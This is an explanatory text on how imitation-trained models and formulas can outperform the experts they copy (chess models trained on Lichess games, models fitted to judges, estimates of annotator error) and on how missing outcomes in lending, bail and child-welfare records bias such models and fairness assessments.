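In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied when a machine trained only to imitate can outperform everyone it imitates. They first proved that plain imitation cannot do this in their basic setting, where every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given case. A perfect imitator's policy is the average of the experts' policies, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's.

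The machine can do better if it samples its answers at a low temperature. If q(y) is the learned probability of answer y, sampling at temperature τ makes the probability of giving that answer proportional to exp(q(y)/τ). As τ approaches zero, the machine gives the most likely answer every time. Zhang and colleagues proved that a low enough temperature beats the best expert exactly when always choosing the most likely answer does, which connects low temperature to majority voting.

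Errors can cancel when a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random, or when each expert is right about a different set of cases and guesses on the rest. Biases can also cancel if they point in different directions. Suppose the right decision on a file is to ask for a guarantor. A strict officer refuses 60% of such files outright, a lenient one approves 60% without a guarantor, and each asks for a guarantor on the other 40%. If they handle equal numbers of these files, the pooled record contains 40% guarantor requests, 30% refusals and 30% approvals. The most common decision is the right one, although each officer is usually wrong.

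To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on human games from the chess website Lichess. They removed games by players whose rating, a measure of playing strength, was above a certain level. The training text gave the moves and results of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network played 300 games against a chess engine at three levels of difficulty, and forfeited a game if it did not produce a legal move in five attempts.

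| Highest player rating in the training games | Result at the lowest temperature |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | Rating of about 1,500 |
| 1,300 | Rating of about 1,500 |
| 1,500 | Did not exceed the cap |

The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Against the engine's weakest level, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some. A weak player may play reasonably until a serious blunder decides the game. If different players make different blunders, each blunder is rare in the pooled record, and a low temperature removes it.

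Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network with the 1,500 cap failed because stronger players' moves are less diverse. A player rated 1,000 may resemble a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of a 1,500 player compared with a 2,000 player. Moves in common positions were indeed most varied in the games with the lowest cap and least varied in those with the highest.

This fits their explanation but doesn't test it directly, because players can vary their moves and still share a misconception. The measure also omits most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. Alternatively, 1,500 may be near the limit for a network of this size that isn't given the board position. The positive result is more secure, because two imitators clearly outplayed everyone they had learned from without being told which moves were good. Zhang and colleagues add that removing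 errors is not evidence that a machine can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Three ways to outdo every demonstrator

Non-experts often share misconceptions, so majority voting does not always correct their errors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two other ways an imitator can outperform all its sources in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They tested all three by inventing a large network of facts about fictional people and places, giving simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of it, and training language models on what the experts wrote.

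**Denoising**, the method from the chess experiment, requires uncorrelated errors. In one test, each expert knew only 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts still answered over 80% of questions correctly at zero temperature. Most experts were wrong about any given fact, but their wrong answers differed, so the right answer was usually the most common. A loan decision has only two options, so all wrong answers are the same, and the right answer is the most common only if most experts choose it.

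**Selection** works without any vote if experts contribute more on subjects they understand. Suppose officer A is right about 90% of farms and 60% of shops, and officer B the reverse. With equal numbers of farms and shops, each is right 75% of the time overall. If A decides 80% of the farm applications and B 80% of the shop applications, a plain imitator is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of the time. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that an imitator can beat both only if

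E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x))(g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r is an expert's expected reward on case x and g is the probability that the expert supplied the record for that case. In other words, the better expert on a case must tend to be the one who handled it. In their simulations, models approached perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1% of the facts, provided that there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

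**Generalisation** combines knowledge that no single expert has. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, the model has to combine the two facts to say where the company's founder was born. This was much harder for the model, which needs training examples that show how to combine facts. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts occur together. Training on varied phrasings raised the figure to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%.

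These facts were constructed to have right answers, and the simulated experts shared no prejudice. If every loan officer underrates younger applicants, a vote will repeat the error, and there is no better-informed officer to select. Voting also treats any minority as mistaken. If three officers in fifteen approve a loan because it would keep a family housed, a machine that always takes the most common decision discards their reason along with the random errors.

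### A model can beat the judge it copies

Psychologists found decades earlier that a simple formula fitted to one person's judgements can be more accurate than the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had used 861 patients' scores on the eleven scales of a personality test to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the eleven scores that best reproduced their ratings, without using any information about the patients' actual diagnoses.

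For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula agreed with the diagnoses better than the psychologist did. The average improvement was small, from a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31, where 1 would be perfect. When Goldberg built each formula from only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, it still did better than the psychologist in 72% of the comparisons.

Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

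r = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²).

R_e measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnosis. R_s measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's own weighted sum, and G measures how closely that sum agrees with the best one. C measures whether the judge notices anything useful that weighted sums miss. For the average psychologist, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77, G was 0.68 and C was 0.08.

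The formula's accuracy is G·R_e, or 0.31, because it always follows its own weights. The psychologist's inconsistency lowers this part to 0.24, while insights outside the formula add back about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the formula therefore removes the inconsistency but also loses those insights. It doesn't change G, so if the judge's weights are wrong, the formula's will be too. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that misconceptions common to several judges will survive this kind of modelling. The assessors' prejudices survived in the St George's admissions program in the same way.

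Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave a correlation of 0.35, higher than the average for formulas fitted to individual psychologists. Fitting a formula to the averaged ratings didn't raise the correlation, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked whether such formulas succeed because they capture the judge's expertise. For comparison, he reported results for formulas whose weights were random in size but not in direction, so that better test scores always counted in a student's favour. The table gives average correlations with the actual outcome.

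| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The fitted weights did no better than random ones in most of these tasks. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) also found that consistently applied random weights outperformed experts in three hiring datasets covering 847 people.

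Dawes also discusses a study by Libby in which 43 real loan officers predicted which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were correct for 74% of firms on average, while formulas fitted to their predictions were correct for 72%. Goldberg then rescaled some very uneven financial ratios and refitted the formulas, and 72% of the new formulas were more accurate than the officers whose predictions they were fitted to. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for 80% of the firms.

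Researchers could make these comparisons because they could check who became psychotic, which students got good grades and which firms failed. They could build the formulas without these outcomes, but they had to know what counts as success to choose the direction of each weight. Someone who thinks a bank should help struggling families might weight income in the opposite direction from a lender.

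### Estimating each judge's errors from disagreement

A bank that can't check its officers' decisions might still learn which officers to trust from how often they disagree with each other. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced a method for medical records in which several people had recorded the same facts about a patient and nobody knew the true answers.

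The method alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each judge's error rates. It can start by provisionally treating the majority's answer in each case as true. It then calculates, for each possible true answer, how often each judge gives that answer and how often they give each of the others. It uses these rates to recalculate which answer is probably true in each case, giving more weight to reliable judges, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

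The main assumption is conditional independence, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) writes as

P(y₁, …, y_M | y) = P(y₁|y) × … × P(y_M|y),

where y is the true answer and y₁ to y_M are the judges' answers. Once the truth is fixed, one judge's answer gives no further information about another's.

For example, suppose three officers are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, and each is equally likely to err in either direction. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. The first and third agree 58% of the time, and the second and third 56%.

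An observer who knows only these three percentages can recover the accuracies. If p₁ and p₂ are two officers' accuracies and A₁₂ is how often they agree, then

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The three rates of agreement give products of 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the two products that involve the first officer and dividing by the third gives (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64. So 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the first officer is right either 90% or 10% of the time.

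If one judge is right 10% of the time, the others must be right 20% and 40% of the time. This reversed solution fits the record perfectly because it also reverses which decisions were right, so more data can't rule it out. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) finds the same ambiguity of sign when it ranks judges by how their answers vary together. An analyst can resolve it by assuming the judges are better than chance. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) builds this in by starting the calculation from the assumption that most annotators are usually right.

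The reversal resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pair, in which the loan officer seeks losses but usually fails to make them. Here the assumption that rules it out, that people judge better than chance, is often safe. It probably holds for doctors recording a patient's symptoms, but this is less clear for loan officers deciding which young people deserve a loan, if that is the question in dispute.

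Dawid and Skene's method came before anyone had worked out when the data determine a unique answer. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) describes later proofs that the data determine one under certain conditions. Some of these proofs use how often three judges give particular combinations of answers.

Those proofs still assume conditional independence, which a shared blind spot violates. In the earlier example, all fifteen officers are wrong on the same 20% of files and independently right on 87.5% of the rest, so any two of them agree on 82.5% of files. An analyst who puts that agreement rate into the formula would estimate each officer's accuracy at about 90%, when it is actually 70%.

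The analyst might notice that the officers are unanimous on too many files. But the votes would look the same if 20% of files were so easy that every officer got them right, provided the right answers are evenly split between approval and refusal. The officers would then really be right 90% of the time. The analyst can't use the pattern of disagreement to tell these easy files from files that all the officers get wrong.

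### Adding a ranking

Extra information can correct errors that all the demonstrators share. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, review methods in which somebody marks some demonstrations as expert, scores a few, or ranks them from worst to best. One approach infers a reward function under which better-ranked demonstrations earn more reward. The machine then tries new behaviour to find what earns the most reward, and the behaviour it finds can be better than the best demonstration.

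Suppose three officers approve 20%, 40% and 60% of younger applicants, and the bank ranks the third officer's work best and the first's worst. If nothing else distinguishes the officers, a reward function that fits this ranking increases with the number of younger people approved. A machine that maximises it may approve every younger applicant, which none of the officers did. A vote among the three would instead follow the middle officer.

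The ranking adds the ranker's view of what better work looks like. If the ranker shares the officers' prejudice and ranks the strictest ones first, the same method will refuse every younger applicant. Even a sound ranking covers only demonstrated behaviour. It can't show whether approving 100% is better than approving 60%, or whether the best rate is somewhere in between. Sagheb and Losey also object that ranking is slow and subjective. Testing new behaviour requires a simulator or real trials, which for a bank would mean real loans.

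### Allowing for small slips

Sagheb and Losey propose a method that needs no rankings or trials. They assume that a demonstrator has in mind a consistent way of doing the task and that the recorded action differs from the intended one by some error. The machine may therefore replace each recorded action with any action within a distance Δ of it. It looks for a policy within these limits that chooses confidently in every situation.

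In symbols, the training minimises

Σ [H(π̂) + D_KL(π̂‖π)],

added up over all recorded actions. Here π is the machine's policy, and π̂ is the same policy restricted to actions within Δ of the recorded one. The entropy H is low when the restricted policy is confident, and the divergence D_KL is low when the full policy rarely goes outside the limit.

If Δ is zero, this is ordinary behavioural cloning. If Δ is large enough to include every action, any policy that gives one definite answer in each situation, even a useless one, is perfect by this measure. Sagheb and Losey illustrate this with noisy demonstrations of a V-shaped curve. As Δ grows, the machine first recovers a cleaner curve, then gradually moves towards a simpler shape that no longer matches the demonstrations.

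The method generally did better than three others on driving, balancing and object-handling tasks, with both real and simulated demonstrators. The main exception was when a simulated demonstrator usually took the optimal action and sometimes a random one. One of the other methods, which concentrates on the most common action, occasionally did best there because, as in majority voting, the most common choice was usually the right one.

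In a final experiment, 20 people used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey, sometimes missing the puck or hitting it off-centre. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and tested each method 50 times. The new method produced significantly more hits than any other.

The simulated errors in these tests did not lean in any one direction, so the tests show little about systematic bias. If everybody hit the puck slightly to the left, the simplest rule consistent with the demonstrations would also be to hit it slightly to the left.

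Choosing Δ requires knowing how far people stray from what they intend. Suppose a loan officer charges older customers 8% interest and younger ones 9%. If Δ is half a percentage point, a flat rate of 8.5% is within Δ of every recorded rate, so the machine could choose it. That would remove the difference whether it was unfair or justified. A decision to approve or refuse a loan can't be adjusted slightly, so the machine must either keep the recorded decision or be free to reverse it.

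### When the copier knows less than the demonstrator

Copying can fail even if the demonstrators make no mistakes. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a confirmed job offer, which they mention in the interview, and the officers approve exactly those applicants. Every decision is right, but nobody writes the job offer in the file. The machine is trained on applications that look identical and have a 50% approval rate, so any rule it learns will be right only half the time. Adding more officers doesn't help, because they already agree about each applicant and the machine still can't tell the applicants apart.

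Dawes's claim that formulas outperform judges covers comparisons where both use the same information, in a form that somebody can code. A formula fitted to these officers' decisions would lack the one fact that explains them, so the claim doesn't settle this case.

The machine can also go wrong by treating its own earlier decisions as if the officers had made them. Suppose the officers give small first loans only to applicants with a job offer. A year later, they raise the limit for all these customers because they know the customers have steady work. The machine copies the first decision by lending to a random half of applicants, and only half of those borrowers have jobs. It then raises the limit for all of them, because every customer with a first loan in the record got a higher limit.

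In the record, a first loan was reliable evidence that the borrower had a job, because the officer had checked. The machine treats its own first loans the same way, although they are not evidence of anything. In a test on past files, it would get every second-stage decision right, but half of those decisions will be wrong once it makes the first loans itself. The bank could avoid this by recording what officers learn in interviews, or by having officers decide from the file alone, which would make their decisions worse but give the machine the same information as the people it copies.

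## Missing outcomes in court, lending and welfare records

A machine that only copies decisions never learns how they turned out. Some records include outcomes, such as whether a borrower repaid or a defendant came back to court, and a machine can use these to tell good decisions from bad ones. But the records show outcomes only for people whom a loan officer approved or a judge released, a problem called selective labels. The outcomes available to the machine therefore depend on the same decisions that may need correcting.

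### Why more files do not help

Let Y* be 1 if an applicant would default on a loan and 0 if they would repay it, whether or not they ever get one. Let D be 1 if the officer approves the application and 0 if not. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, define the recorded outcome as

Y = Y* if D = 1, and Y is missing if D = 0.

The bank wants to know P(Y* = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with file X would default. Its loan records give P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of default among applicants with that file whom an officer approved. The two usually differ if the officer noticed something outside the file that affected both the decision and the risk of default.

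In the earlier example of the unrecorded job offers, half of the applicants have an offer, and officers approve all of them and nobody else. Suppose that 5% of applicants with an offer would default, and 40% of those without one. Their files look identical, so the true default rate for this kind of file is 22.5%. But only applicants with an offer received loans, so the default rate in the record is 5%.

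Another 100,000 files would only make the bank more certain of the 5%. Testing the model on past loans wouldn't expose the mistake either, because those loans also went to people with job offers. In general, as the number of cases grows, a model's measured error approaches its error among approved applicants, which can differ greatly from its error among all applicants.

### What two officers reveal together

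Even with no assumptions about the people an officer refused, the record limits what the default rate could have been if everyone had been approved. Suppose Officer A decides 1,000 applications and approves 600, and 60 of these borrowers default. If A had approved everyone, the default rate would have been 6% if none of the other 400 applicants defaulted and 46% if all of them did. The range is 40 percentage points wide because A refused 40% of applicants, and more decisions at the same rates would not narrow it.

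Officer B decides another 1,000 applications and approves 800, of whom 96 default. The same calculation gives a range of 9.6% to 29.6%. If the bank assigned applications to the two officers at random, the two pools should have about the same underlying default rate, so B's narrower range applies to A's pool too.

With several officers, each of whom sets a lower and an upper limit, the bank can use the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

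max_z P(D = 1, Y* = 1 | Z = z) ≤ P(Y* = 1) ≤ min_z [P(D = 1, Y* = 1 | Z = z) + P(D = 0 | Z = z)],

where Z is the officer who decided the case. The bank can do this separately for each kind of file. Chen, Li and Mao proved that nobody can narrow the range further without another assumption, because every value inside it is compatible with the record.

B's range lies entirely inside A's, so A's decisions add nothing in this example. But a strict officer's decisions can still narrow the range. If Officer C approved only 700 of 1,000 applicants and 110 of those 700 defaulted, the lower limit would rise to 11%, because C's poor choices would have revealed defaulters whom B had avoided.

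Outside knowledge can also narrow the range. If the bank is sure that no refused applicant had more than a 50% chance of defaulting, at most about 100 of B's 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, and the upper limit falls to 19.6%.

A machine can learn from such ranges by choosing the prediction with the smallest error in the worst case. With two possible outcomes, this means predicting default whenever the midpoint of the range is above 50%. Chen, Li and Mao tested this on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers who partly relied on information missing from the files, then hid the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. Their method predicted repayment better than a model trained only on the remaining loans, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on the missing information. However, real lenders had already approved all 10,459 loans,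 so the data still leave out the people those lenders turned away.

### Comparing a model with an officer

The bank may only need to know whether a model would choose borrowers better than Officer A does, not everyone's default rate. This is still difficult, because the model would approve some people whom A refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way around this called contraction, which uses the more lenient officer's records.

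The bank starts with B's 800 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows. The model ranks them by predicted risk, and the bank removes the riskiest until 600 remain, the number A approved. It then counts the defaults among those 600. B's borrowers had 96 defaults and A's had 60, so the model does better than A if the 200 people removed include more than 36 defaulters. Removing 200 at random would remove about 24 defaulters. If using the model removes 50, then 46 remain, 14 fewer than A had with the same number of loans.

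Contraction doesn't require guessing how refused applicants would have behaved. But it tests the model only on people B approved, so if B is good at spotting bad risks in interviews, some of the model's measured performance is due to B's screening. It also can't compare the model with an officer more lenient than B.

### Bail in New York City

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) applied this reasoning to judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, these judges must consider only whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Their 2017 working paper describes 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

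The researchers trained a model on the released defendants to predict failure to appear from their age, current charge and criminal record, but not their race. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

The judges may have assessed the risk correctly but thought detention so harmful that they would accept such odds. But if judges who simply tolerate a lot of risk became stricter, we would expect them to detain the riskiest people first. To see whether judges do this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day. Among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics had no apparent connection with the judge's leniency.

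The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next most lenient fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. Only about a third of the extra people the second group detained were among the riskiest 12% of defendants, although all of them could have been. The rest were lower-risk.

The researchers then used contraction, in which they started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and used the model to choose whom else to detain. Detaining an extra 6.6% of defendants this way reduced failures to appear by 20.1%, compared with 9.9% for the second group of judges.

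The most lenient judges might have been unusually good at using information from the courtroom, in which case their skill would have improved the model's results. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people these judges had released, and used it to predict the behaviour of people released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had been especially good at screening out hidden risks, the model would have underestimated the risk in the stricter judges' cases. Its predictions were about right for all four groups of stricter judges.

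### What the researchers assumed about detained defendants

The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model decides every case and releases some people whom judges had detained. At the judges' detention rate, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%, or the court could detain 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear.

Contraction can't produce these figures, because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues assumed that these defendants would have failed to appear as often as released defendants with similar records. In their example of how this could go wrong, judges never release young people with gang tattoos, which predict failure to appear but are not in the data. The researchers would then give young people with tattoos the lower risk of those without them.

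They therefore tried much more pessimistic assumptions. At each level of predicted risk, they kept the original assumption only for the share of defendants that the most lenient judges would release. In the worst case, they assumed that everyone else would have failed to appear. The model still cut failures to appear by roughly 14% (58% of the original reduction) or detention by roughly 19% (44% of the original reduction). The gains remain this large because most of them come from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose behaviour is therefore on record.

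The gains were smaller in a national dataset of 151,461 people charged with felonies. The model reduced failures to appear and re-arrests by 18.8% at the same release rate, or detention by 24.5% with no increase in either. That dataset doesn't identify the judges, so the researchers could not use differences in leniency to check their assumption about detained defendants.

All these simulations assume that judges would follow the model completely. Their results also depend on what judges are trying to achieve. A judge might release a risky defendant who supports a family, and the data did not include family or employment. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law makes the decision depend on a prediction. They warn that the same method would be misleading for sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, and nobody has measured those.

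The researchers tested some other possible aims. Ranking New York defendants by their risk of failing to appear also reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. The Black and Hispanic share of the jail population rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but the researchers could prevent this increase with almost no loss of accuracy.

Kleinberg and colleagues also cite a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, in which eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on predicted risk. These judges moved their decisions closer to the guidelines, which suggests that their earlier decisions were not the best by their own standards, though they may also have been deferring to official advice. The economist Ashesh Rambachan has since developed a formal test for distinguishing mistakes from unusual preferences.

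### A model of the judges does better than the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict whether a judge would detain a defendant, without using data on defendants' behaviour after release. They repeated the contraction exercise with this model, detaining people in order of their predicted likelihood of being detained by a judge. The table compares this model with the second-most lenient fifth of judges and with the model trained on defendants' behaviour.

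| Who chooses the extra people to detain | Fall in failures to appear if detention rises by 6.6 points | Rise in detention needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of the judges | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model of defendants' behaviour | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of the judges lacks some information they have, including a defendant's manner and clothes and a judge's experience of how similar cases turned out. Its better results could have come merely from pooling the views of many judges, so the researchers also trained separate models on individual judges with at least 5,000 cases each. These models also did better than the actual decisions.

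Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever makes judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, adds more noise than useful information. Goldberg found the same improvement when he replaced clinical psychologists with formulas fitted to their ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues' bail study extends this finding to real decisions with serious consequences. It also deals with missing outcomes, a problem that researchers had largely ignored in earlier comparisons of people and formulas.

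In the table, the model of the judges achieves half of the possible reduction in detention and about a third of the possible improvement in court appearances. Achieving the rest required data on how defendants behaved, because a model of the judges, like Goldberg's formulas, repeats any consistent mistake in the decisions it was fitted to.

### Turning a range into a single number

Officers A and B narrowed the pool's default rate to between 9.6% and 29.6%. A bank that wants a single number has to assume something about the people they refused. Chen, Li and Mao give a formula for one such estimate,

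P(Y* = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X),

where DY is 1 for an approved loan that defaults and 0 otherwise. With two officers, this is the difference in their defaults divided by the difference in their approvals. B approved 200 more people than A and had 36 more defaults, so the estimate is 18%.

The formula is correct only if an applicant's risk of default is unrelated to how much more likely B is than A to approve them. This would be true if B were 20 percentage points more likely to approve every applicant, whatever came up in the interview. The extra 200 borrowers would then be typical of all applicants. But if A approves the safest applicants and B also approves the next safest, the extra borrowers are typical only by coincidence. Chen, Li and Mao think this assumption is often implausible. In their loan experiment, the method based on ranges did better even when they had built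 the data to satisfy the assumption, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate accurately.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use a different assumption. They imagine a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. If cases reach judges at random, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants. No New York judge is that lenient, but some release 85% of defendants or more, so the researchers take the trend in misconduct rates among the defendants whom lenient judges release and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

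Loan officer A approves 60% of applicants, and 10% of those borrowers default, while B approves 80%, and 12% default. If the default rate rises in a straight line with the approval rate, it reaches 14% when an officer approves everyone. The table compares this estimate with those based on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Default rate for all 1,000 applicants | Implied default rate for the 200 B refused |
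|---|---|---|
| Nobody B refused would default | 9.6% | 0% |
| People B refused resemble those B approved | 12% | 12% |
| The trend from A to B continues in a straight line | 14% | 22% |
| B's extra borrowers are typical of all applicants | 18% | 42% |
| Everybody B refused would default | 29.6% | 100% |

The bank can test the second assumption by comparing the two officers. The assumption gives a default rate of 10% for A's record and 12% for B's. If the pools are comparable and the difference persists in larger samples, the assumption must be wrong for at least one officer. The bank can't use two officers to test whether the trend is straight, because any two points lie on a straight line. With dozens of judges, researchers can see whether the trend is straight over the range they observe, but not whether it stays straight up to 100%.

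### Did the judges treat equal risks equally?

The missing outcomes also determine whether a difference in approval rates is unfair. In the first section's example, the officer approved 80% of older and 40% of younger applicants, and 320 older and 160 younger borrowers repaid. Since 400 applicants in each group would have repaid, the officer approved 80% of the reliable older applicants but only 40% of the reliable younger ones. If only 200 younger applicants would have repaid, the files would look the same, but the officer would have approved 80% of the reliable applicants in both groups.

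In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2021), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull applied this reasoning to New York. They extrapolated from lenient judges to estimate how many white and Black defendants would fail to appear or be re-arrested if released. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. The researchers estimate that 4.2 points of this gap (62%) remain among defendants who would behave the same way after release.

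Their 2024 study applied the idea to risk scores. An ordinary model, trained on released defendants, gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points higher than those of white defendants who would behave the same way. Some of this gap comes from criminal records. If police and prosecutors treat Black people more harshly, a Black defendant will tend to have more convictions than an equally risky white defendant, and a model that counts convictions will give the Black defendant a higher score.

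To remove the gap, Arnold and colleagues estimated how much each item in the record differs between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and subtracted that difference before training the model. This required outcomes for all defendants, so they extrapolated the averages they needed from the lenient judges.

Correcting only for the missing outcomes reduced the predictions' average squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the records as well removed the gap and kept the error 12.1% below the ordinary model's. So most of the gap came from the information in the records, and knowing how detained defendants would have behaved would not have removed it.

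The large gain in accuracy seems at odds with the bail study, where Kleinberg and colleagues found little sign that detained defendants differed from released ones with similar records. This may be partly because the two studies used different kinds of model. Arnold and colleagues used a simple weighted sum of 12 items, which may extrapolate badly from released defendants to detained ones.

Their estimates also take the outcome as given. A re-arrest depends on where police patrol as well as on what a person does. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could produce a difference in measured risk. They hold such influences fixed to isolate the effect of the judges' decisions, so their method would not correct a bias in the arrests.

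### When the missing outcomes do not matter

Some decision rules are so poor that a better rule can be found without the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study rules that affect two groups of people. They judge each rule by its error rate in each group and by a measure of unfairness, such as the difference between the groups' approval rates. A rule is on the "frontier" if no other rule does better on one of these measures without doing worse on another.

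Without assumptions about how officers chose whom to approve, the record usually only narrows the frontier to a region. But Liu and colleagues derive a test for whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current rule on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single replacement that makes fewer errors in both groups and is no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

Suppose each of two age groups contains 100 homeowners and 100 renters, and a bank's current rule approves every renter and refuses every homeowner. In earlier years, officers approved 80 of every 100 homeowners and 80 of every 100 renters in each group. Of those 80, 72 homeowners and 24 renters repaid. At least 72 of every 100 homeowners are therefore reliable, compared with at most 44 of every 100 renters, even if all 20 refused renters would have repaid.

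In each age group of 200, the current rule refuses at least 72 homeowners who would repay and approves at least 56 renters who would default, so it gets at least 128 decisions wrong. Approving homeowners and refusing renters would get at most 72 wrong. Both rules approve half of each age group, so switching wouldn't change this measure of fairness.

This could be useful to regulators, because American employment law can prohibit a selection procedure if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer equally well. Liu and colleagues also show that the data determine the whole frontier if two conditions hold. Among people with the same file, those with a recorded outcome must be typical of those without one, and every kind of applicant must have some chance of approval. The October 2026 draft contains proofs but no applications to real records.

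### Expert agreement as a substitute outcome

Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers provides no information about people whom all of them refuse. If no officer ever lends to anyone under 21, the default rate for under-21s could be anything from 0% to 100%. Courts have similar cases, such as people arrested for murder in New Hampshire, who may be ineligible for release before trial. Standard statistical corrections also fail in these cases, because they give extra weight to approved people who resemble those refused, and there are none.

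*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes using the experts' agreement to fill this gap. A model first learns to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of the decision that would reveal the outcome, the method assumes the experts are right and records their prediction as the outcome. For other cases, the method uses only real outcomes.

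They tested this on 83,311 reports to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, concerning 47,305 children. Call workers decide which reports to investigate. For investigated reports, the county's records show whether the authorities removed the child from home within two years. For the rest, if workers would almost certainly dismiss a report, the method counts it as one that would not have led to removal.

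This made little difference to overall accuracy, probably because workers consistently dismissed few kinds of report. In a second test with partly invented data, a model trained only on investigated reports did poorly on those that workers consistently dismissed, and adding the workers' judgments fixed this. But the researchers had created the data so that workers were always right to dismiss these reports. The test therefore shows that the method can transfer correct expert knowledge to a machine, but it doesn't test whether experts who agree are usually correct.

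A later study, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), addresses a different fault in the record. Removal from home is a narrow measure of danger, because a visit or other help may protect a child without removing them from home. A model trained only to predict removal could give such a child a low score, even if every experienced call worker would investigate.

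Usually only one worker assesses each report, so the researchers had to infer where workers agreed. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and calculated how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model is confident because of many workers' decisions, the workers probably agree about cases of that kind. If its confidence comes mainly from one worker's decisions, the workers may not actually agree. The final model learns from the workers' decisions where they seem to agree and from recorded removals elsewhere. It was significantly more precise at identifying high-risk cases that removals don't capture.

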